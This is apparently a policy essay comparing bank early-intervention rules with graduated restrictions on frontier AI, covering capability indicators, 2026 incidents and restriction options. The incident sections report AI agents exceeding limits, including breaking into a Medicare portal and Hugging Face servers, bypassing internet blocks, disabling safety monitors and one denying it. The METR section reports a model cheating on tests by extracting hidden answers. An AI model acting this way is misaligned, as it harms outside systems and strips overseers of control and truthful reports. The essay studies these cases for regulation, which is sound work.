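But the weakness behind the run had been building since interest rates began to rise a year earlier. A simplified example shows how a slow loss can lead to a fast run. A bank holds $100 million of government bonds, owes depositors $90 million and has $10 million of capital. It classifies the bonds as held to maturity, so its reported capital ratio stays at 10 percent until withdrawals force it to sell some of them at the market price.

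| Fall in the bonds' market price | Withdrawals that would use up the bank's capital ($ millions) | Share of all deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount would | – |
| 10% | 90 | 100% |
| 15% | 57 | 63% |
| 20% | 40 | 44% |
| 25% | 30 | 33% |

After a 15 percent fall, for example, the bank must sell bonds that it records at $67 million to raise $57 million, and the $10 million loss uses up its capital. The further prices fall, the smaller the run needed to make the bank fail. Once the fall exceeds 10 percent, the bonds are also worth less than the deposits, so customers who leave early get all their money and uninsured customers who wait may not. Minor bad news can then start a run.

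A bank can therefore decline slowly and still fail in a sudden run. American Banker notes that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all suffered massive runs in 2023, but that runs tend to follow from weaker fundamentals. Earlier losses largely determine whether a bank is vulnerable to a run, and the run then determines the day it fails. A ladder of graduated restrictions has to work while those losses are building, before a run begins.

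### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Growth in AI capabilities can look gradual or sudden depending on the measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one estimate of a model's general ability. The best model's score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since September 2024.

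Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, followed a very different pattern. People can solve all of its games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

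Averaging explains part of the contrast. If an index weighted ten tests equally, and the score on one jumped by 60 points while the others didn't change, the index would rise by only 6 points. Epoch's method is more complicated than a plain average, but it also dampens a jump on one test. Scores on different tests also tend to jump at different times. Models have nearly mastered some tests, are improving quickly on others and still can't do the rest, so the index can rise steadily even if no single score does.

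Steady improvement can also cause a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 equally difficult steps, and one mistake ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Increasing the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent raises success on the whole task by 70 percentage points. Some dangerous abilities probably work this way, since carrying out a cyberattack or producing a weapon requires many steps. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better than the table's figures at every per-step success rate, so its progress might look less abrupt.

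A score can also jump without any change in the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with different software around it. That software used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. A developer could therefore cross a capability threshold just by improving the software around an existing model.

If a regulator had set thresholds at 20, 40 and 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3, these scores would have crossed the lowest in July and the other two together in September. Banks skip capital categories in much the same way. Still, the rise took about six months and had a visible halfway point, so it would have seemed sudden to a regulator who tests once a year but not to one who tests every new model. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure danger. A high score on unfamiliar games may indicate how well a model adapts, but not whether it will break into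 a hospital's computers.

### Four OpenAI incidents in 2026

Tests show what a model can do, while four incidents at OpenAI in 2026, described below, provide some evidence of how quickly models' actual behaviour can become a problem. In each, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) went beyond the limits OpenAI had set.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI learned of it | Outcome |
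|---|---|---|---|
| Posting to GitHub | Undated, probably by June | Undated | Research results became public |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | An agent obtained non-public data, apparently without patient records |
| Hugging Face attack | 10–13 July | 20 July | Agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code collections |
| Internet bypass | 20 September | During the training run | An agent put questions to an outside chatbot |

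OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the GitHub incident. Staff were trying out a model built to work alone for long periods, and told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat system. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions, then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own work. The harm was trivial. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model because of this and similar incidents and restored it several weeks before 20 July, so the posting probably dates from June or earlier.

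The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was more serious, and OpenAI took much longer to find it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent researching medical spending broke into the scheme's statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal.

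Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that no notification came until 10 September. He also said an investigation would look into why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

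The Hugging Face attack had the most visible build-up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training that began in May. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. Agents that were supposed to work separately began using an improvised message board to share what they had found.

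An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the people who later had to respond did not know what the team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed its evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

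The attack came about six weeks after the earliest sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed, and two weeks after the June alert. Section 38 gives an undercapitalized bank about six weeks to submit a capital plan, so a ladder of restrictions with similar deadlines could have finished its first step only as the attack began. But six weeks was more than enough time to stop an evaluation, if the right people had understood the warnings.

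OpenAI then took about nine days to discover that its agents were inside another company. Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and linked its agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

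The behaviour behind the attack also seems to have grown gradually. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that, as training went on, agents tried more often to probe systems they were not supposed to touch and sent each other more unauthorized messages. Training sometimes rewarded agents that cheated in this way, which probably strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI could have measured the increase, but nobody was tracking it at the time, so it did not affect the company's decisions.

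The evaluation ran without the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and the lack of these safeguards made the danger much greater. OpenAI later found that including them could reduce its models' tendency to break into computer systems during this kind of evaluation more than a hundredfold. Even if its models improve slowly, a developer can sharply increase the risk in a single decision by removing a safeguard, whereas a bank can't lose its capital so easily by changing a setting.

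OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack using what it had learned about that behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, a day is enough time to stop a run but not to negotiate over it.

The evidence for the warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. It asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited their analysis to 7–13 July. OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it had missed, though it may have left out others.

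### Whether earlier incidents warned of later ones

In the Hugging Face case, the early signs were clearly linked to the attack, since they involved some of the same models, the same internal service and the same behaviour. The links between separate incidents are weaker.

The GitHub posting had shown that a persistent model might work around its restrictions, and OpenAI responded by adding monitoring for that model. But it didn't run its monitoring on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the GitHub incident and reported no serious circumvention since it had restored access. That same day, it learned that other agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement was apparently true of the model it described, but a company's best-monitored model is a poor basis for judging the whole company.

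The Medicare breach came three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and might have been a useful warning, but OpenAI found it only after the attack.

Agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki earlier in the year, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes events that closely paralleled those of July. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI might still have learned from the incident, but regulators and other developers could not learn from it while it was undisclosed.

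By September OpenAI had strengthened its controls, and they partly worked. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company had assumed, in its safety case for the training run, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff weren't sure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

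The delay in detection fell from up to 54 days for the Medicare breach to about nine for Hugging Face and apparently hours in September. The improvement seems real, because OpenAI had added monitoring in the meantime, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend. The 54 days also partly reflect when OpenAI started looking, because the review that found the Medicare breach came after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may not have found every breach.

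On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Nine days later it said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that these did not appear to expose non-public information. The incidents may have been more spread out than their disclosure in September.

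### Small incidents and larger harms

The damage did not grow steadily from one incident to the next. The third of the four incidents, in July, was the worst, and the September bypass was far less harmful. A regulator who expected each incident to be slightly worse than the last would have been wrong both times.

These cases also cannot be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose OpenAI had reviewed a billion runs and found no catastrophe. Even if every run carried the same risk, that record would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate of up to three catastrophes per billion runs. And the risk varies between runs, because new models are more capable and agents can cooperate.

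Thousands of banks have failed, so Correia and colleagues could establish that bank failures usually develop slowly. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check how much warning would precede one. The Hugging Face attack is reasonable evidence that agents can show signs of dangerous behaviour for weeks before they do serious damage. But it is only one case, and those agents were trying to complete difficult tasks, which led them to make many clumsy attempts that left traces.

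An agent that hid its actions would give less warning. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring in October, and that one of them denied doing so.

Deliberate misuse might give even less warning. A terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon would have good reason to avoid odd behaviour, and each question might look like ordinary research. The model's ability to help might still have grown over months of testing, so its developer could notice the danger in test results before anyone exploited it. But there might be no small attack before the large one, and restrictions that tightened only after incidents would then still be at their lowest level when the large attack came.

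## Which AI indicators would give early enough warning

If the first sign of misuse might be a major attack, restrictions have to depend on indicators that change before incidents occur. At least seven indicators are candidates, and each has a serious weakness.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | Who controls the figure | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Before training starts | The developer, though large runs leave bills and records | Loosely |
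| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can do specific harmful things | Once a model exists, often before release | Whoever runs the tests | Closely, for the dangers tested |
| Task length | How long a task a model can complete | Once a model exists | The tester, if the developer allows access | Loosely |
| AI's share of AI research | How much research AI carries out | Possibly before other abilities jump | The developer | Indirectly |
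| Quality of safeguards | How well protections resist attack | After long testing | The developer and its testers | Closely, but proof is never complete |
| Near misses | Failures that stopped short of serious harm | After a safeguard has failed | Mostly the developer | Closely, if someone notices them |
| Harm already done | Deaths, injuries and damage | Too late | Nobody | Exactly |

### Training compute

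Compute gives the earliest warning, but a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that is efficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a compute threshold in its blueprint but calls it an "imperfect proxy". It wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator that tracked only compute would have missed the acceleration.

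Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed that month, would capture some gains in efficiency because it measures the result of training. But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level might have allowed all of that progress.

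Compute still seems useful for deciding which developers a law should cover, but it is a poor way to decide when a particular model has become dangerous.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Testing a model for a specific harmful ability is more direct, although a reluctant developer can influence the result.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show how quickly test results can change. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 208 days later. Both changes could have happened between two annual reviews. However, the February rating was a precaution, so that model may not have reached the threshold, and two dates can't establish a trend.

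Tests can also become too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This matters because developers read that reasoning to check for misbehaviour. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, probably managed 15 to 40 minutes, but it solved so many of the tasks that the researchers could not give a confident estimate.

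A test that checks only the final result can miss dangerous behaviour on the way there. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process. The article also describes how weak government testing is in the United States. The federal evaluation centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Private evaluators do some of this work, but developers can limit their access or stop using them.

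### Task length

METR's best-known measure estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. (This is the time a person would need, and the model is usually several times faster.)

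*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the drop came from a change in the set of tasks used for the test. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

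The measure reached its ceiling later that year. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so METR had few tasks left on which the best models still failed. In March, METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, after the correction of one error reduced recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

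In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
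| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that one scoring decision would change the estimate as much as 18 months of progress. Even under METR's usual scoring rule, the confidence interval covers three doublings, or about a year of progress.

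A regulator would also have to decide how reliably a model must complete a task before that ability counts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 percent success, but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. The longer figure is probably more relevant to misuse, since an attacker who fails can often try again.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that they were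 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give him some support. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on this work was around three hours. But the success rate had doubled from 23 percent in March. Breaking into a server may also resemble METR's tasks more than OpenAI's research does, because it's obvious whether the attempt has worked.

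METR released a new version in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but they also take longer to create and to time people on. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

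Task-length results can also arrive late or not at all. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, METR skips some models, and Metavert found no new entry on METR's public tracker between 8 May and 6 October. Task length therefore seems better suited to showing the general pace of progress than to triggering a restriction on a particular model.

### AI's share of AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, so its role in that research may be the most valuable leading indicator. Developers hold nearly all the evidence, and OpenAI thinks they should have to track and publish it.

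In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. A regulator receiving quarterly reports might have seen only one figure in between. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so an error in how those models judge research would directly affect the index.

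The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI took over 26 percent of a research project and finished its part instantly, while people did the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 74 percent as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the AI's work, and larger if AI did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

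Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, so surveys seem a poor guide to overall progress.

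Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. An estimated speedup of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, can't show whether Anthropic has passed 2.

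Anthropic was slow to say that it might have crossed the acceleration threshold. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought it already had.

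People outside Anthropic could hardly have noticed the change sooner. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Even now, outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder but said that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry about publication is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the details from a regulator.

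The share of research that AI leads can change early, but it is hard to interpret. The pace of progress is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but METR needed about a year of scores to estimate it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to file auditable figures on autonomous computing and human review, and these might be a better basis for an early trigger than either measure.

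### Safeguards, near misses and harm

A capability test can be a leading indicator of harm. Proof that safeguards are adequate usually comes later, because the developer has to build them and testers then have to attack them.

Testing a safeguard can take a long time. If 300 independent attempts to get past it all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, attackers might succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take around 30,000 failed attempts, and real attackers may invent methods that the testers never tried. Changing the model or the safeguard can also make earlier results outdated. A regulator that assumes safeguards work until someone breaks them will therefore learn of the danger late.

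A drop in observed misbehaviour can also be misleading. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less often, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Counts of near misses have a similar problem, because a developer that monitors more closely will find more of them. OpenAI discovered some of its incidents of 2026 only by searching old records. If the trigger were based on the raw count, developers could face restrictions because they monitored more closely. The number of near misses per thousand runs reviewed, together with how long each went unnoticed, would be more informative.

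Harm already done is the clearest evidence and the least useful for prevention. It can still show whether the other indicators worked.

### Mehta's three metrics

Mehta's Basel-style proposal combines several of these indicators. Two of its three metrics have formulas:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Cumulative red-team hours = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

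Each of the four weighting factors is at most 1, and an hour of testing counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access. The third metric, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and combines results on how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint under pressure. Mehta describes the score in words but gives no formula.

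The paper's worked example, Model X, is an internal research agent with about 400 users. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative red-team hours | (1,200 × 0.3 × 1) + (400 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (80 × 1 × 0.4) | 588 | At least 1,000 |
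| Alignment robustness score | Result on a standard set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The best estimates of Model X's autonomy and reach, 0.70 and 0.15, would give 3.15 × 10²⁵ and keep it out of the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so Mehta uses the upper end of each range, which means that withholding information leads to stricter treatment. The developer must cut the model's connection to its production software until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, isolate the model's network more tightly and commission an independent evaluation.

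Mehta bases the ordinary requirements on trailing measures, which cover a recent period of weeks to a few quarters, so one well-timed result does little to change them. Forward-looking triggers can tighten controls immediately, for example when a model crosses a threshold in a dangerous-capability test. A regulator would also track how quickly compute-at-risk was growing across the largest developers and tighten requirements for all of them during a surge. The regulator would not be bound by the growth figure but would have to explain its decision publicly.

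Mixing trailing and forward-looking measures seems sensible, because trailing measures react slowly to a sudden jump and forward-looking ones are easier to game. However, Mehta scores each model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, which always gets a 1. If a new system is twice as autonomous as the previous leader, it gets a 1 and the old leader drops to 0.5. The industry's total could therefore stay flat or even fall while its models became more autonomous. An absolute scale would avoid this, though someone would have to keep extending it.

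Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. AI has no accounting identity to audit and no equivalent of the market prices through which investors constantly reassess a bank's risk. Capabilities can change within weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to exercise judgement. A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a misaligned system has spread. Mehta accepts that the metrics could therefore create a false sense of rigour, and wants to test them in trial exercises before anyone relies on them.

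### How far an ability grows before anyone acts

An indicator gives early warning only if someone can act on it in time. If an ability doubles every D days, and action comes L days after a measurement, the ability grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

Suppose a model crosses a trigger just after its developer has filed a quarterly report. The regulator learns of it 90 days later, takes 30 days to review the model and gives the developer 7 days to respond, for a total delay of 127 days. The 30-day and 7-day periods come from the fictional Unicorn AI case.

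If the developer instead had to report the result within four business days, as the blueprint requires for major changes in research automation, the delay would be about 43 days, counting a weekend in the reporting period. The table is for a regulator that wants to act before models can complete 40-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | Growth in 127 days | Trigger needed | Growth in 43 days | Trigger needed |
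|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 days (about seven months) | 1.5 times | 26 hours | 1.2 times | 35 hours |
| 122 days (about four months) | 2.1 times | 19 hours | 1.3 times | 31 hours |
| 89 days | 2.7 times | 15 hours | 1.4 times | 29 hours |

With quarterly reports and a doubling time of 89 days, the trigger would have to be little more than a third of the feared level. This is the only one of the six triggers in the table below 16 hours, the level at which METR considered its tests unreliable before the November update. Prompt reporting would allow a higher trigger, which would restrict fewer models that pose no real danger.

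The 127 days assume the worst timing. A model is as likely to cross the trigger late in the quarter as early, so the average wait for the next report is 45 days and the average total delay is 82. In 82 days, the ability would grow by a factor of 1.6 at a doubling time of 122 days, or 1.9 at 89 days. Other assumptions shorten the estimate. The calculation treats the measurement as exact and immediately available, although METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. It also assumes that the developer has an adequate safeguard working within 7 days, whereas in the Unicorn AI case the company only had to submit a plan by then. However, an order to stop using the model as soon as the report arrived would shorten the delay by 37 days.

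A doubling time estimated from the past may also be too long if progress is accelerating. If it fell from 122 to 61 days, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 4.2 in 127 days, and the trigger for 40-hour tasks would have to be set at about 9.5 hours. The calculation assumes that each doubling of task length brings the same increase in danger, which Fithian's results give little reason to expect.

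The formula also describes steady growth, but developers introduce new models one at a time. If one model can handle 10-hour tasks and the next 40-hour tasks, a trigger at 19 hours gives no warning. In that case, the regulator would need test results for the new model before the developer's own staff began to use it, and ideally while it was still in training.

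## Which restrictions suit each step of an AI ladder

An early trigger helps only if the restriction attached to it reduces the danger. In banking, bans on dividends and bonuses keep capital in the bank, the growth limit stops the bank from adding risks, and receivership takes control away from its owners.

The growth limit carries over to AI most easily. A developer can create more danger by training a larger model, admitting more users or connecting a model to more tools, and a regulator could limit any of these.

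A ban on dividends has no obvious counterpart for AI developers, because keeping money in an AI company doesn't make its models safer in the way that keeping money in a bank helps it absorb losses. A developer needs to conserve the margin between what its models could do and what its safeguards can stop, which it builds with computing power and skilled staff. A regulator could require a restricted developer to meet its security needs before spending on anything else. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in spring 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old work.

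Receivership is the hardest step to copy for AI. A receiver can sell a failed bank's loans to a healthy bank, but selling a dangerous model to another developer would only move the danger. A regulator might instead take over one decision, such as whether to restart a model.

### Deployment corrections and coordinated pausing

Researchers have been working on partial restrictions for several years. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe what a developer could do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. They list five kinds of restriction:

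- limits on users, such as blocking some people or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour;
- limits on abilities, such as filtering out dangerous answers;
- limits on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or web browsing;
- shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model to destroying it.

Developers would choose from these restrictions according to the threat. In a hypothetical case, a company raises its cap on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some people use them to destabilize a small country's government, and other agents steal computer chip secrets. The company restores the earlier cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later.

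A cap works when the harm depends on running many agents for a long time. It would do little about a model that could explain how to make a pathogen, since one answer might be enough. A ladder with a fixed order of steps therefore has to allow for the fact that a mild restriction can be right for some dangers and useless for others.

O'Brien and colleagues would automate some restrictions, especially where a failure could spread quickly, and leave others to people. They also mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August 2026. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. When an agent bypassed the block on internet access in September, they took about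 two and a half hours, which was five times the limit if the alert was top-priority.

A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Coordinated pausing, another idea from 2023, tries to prevent this. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops the related work and notifies other developers, who stop similar work until they have adequate safeguards. Pausing could rest on voluntary promises, contracts or law. Voluntary promises are easy to break, and an agreement between competitors to stop work might raise antitrust problems, so a legal requirement seems the most reliable. In August 2026, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible".

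### The available restrictions, from mild to severe

| Restriction | Danger it reduces | Can outsiders check compliance? | Main cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing and reporting | Abilities that nobody has noticed | Yes, if they can repeat the tests | Staff time and some delay | Easily |
| Stronger security | Theft of a model, or agents breaking out | Partly, by trying to break in or out | Engineering work and slower research | Yes, but this would rarely be wise |
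| Limits on users or tools | Misuse, especially on a large scale | Yes, from access records | Lost sales and excluded honest users | Within hours |
| Limits on internal use | Accidents before release | Only with access to internal records | Slower research | Within hours |
| Hold on larger training runs | More dangerous future models | Partly, from computing records | Lost time and unused chips | Yes, apart from the lost time |
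| Withdrawal of a model | Harm from that model | Easily for public access, less so for internal use | Customers' products stop working | Yes, if the customers come back |
| Suspension of development | New abilities and accidents in training | Only with records of nearly all the developer's computing | Most of the company's research | Slowly, because each project needs checking |

Testing can itself cause accidents, even though it seems harmless enough to require at the first sign of trouble. Both the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during evaluations of models without their usual safeguards. Any requirement for more testing should therefore come with better security.

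Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. Before the evaluation, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, so they can find weaknesses in the environment. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a way out of the environment. A monitor should end the test if the model leaves its permitted scope.

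A developer can block one group of users only if it knows who belongs to that group. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that developers should consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A regulator would have to require developers to collect this information in advance, or its narrow restrictions could turn into complete shutdowns.

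Restricting one model may not slow a developer down much. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research systems. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, where models practise tasks and receive rewards for success, the chips assigned to Astra fell by 59.2 percent the following week. But the chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

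The restriction still reduced the risk of an accident with Astra. But a regulator who wants to slow progress while safeguards catch up would need to limit all large training runs, or make the developer use the freed chips for safety work.

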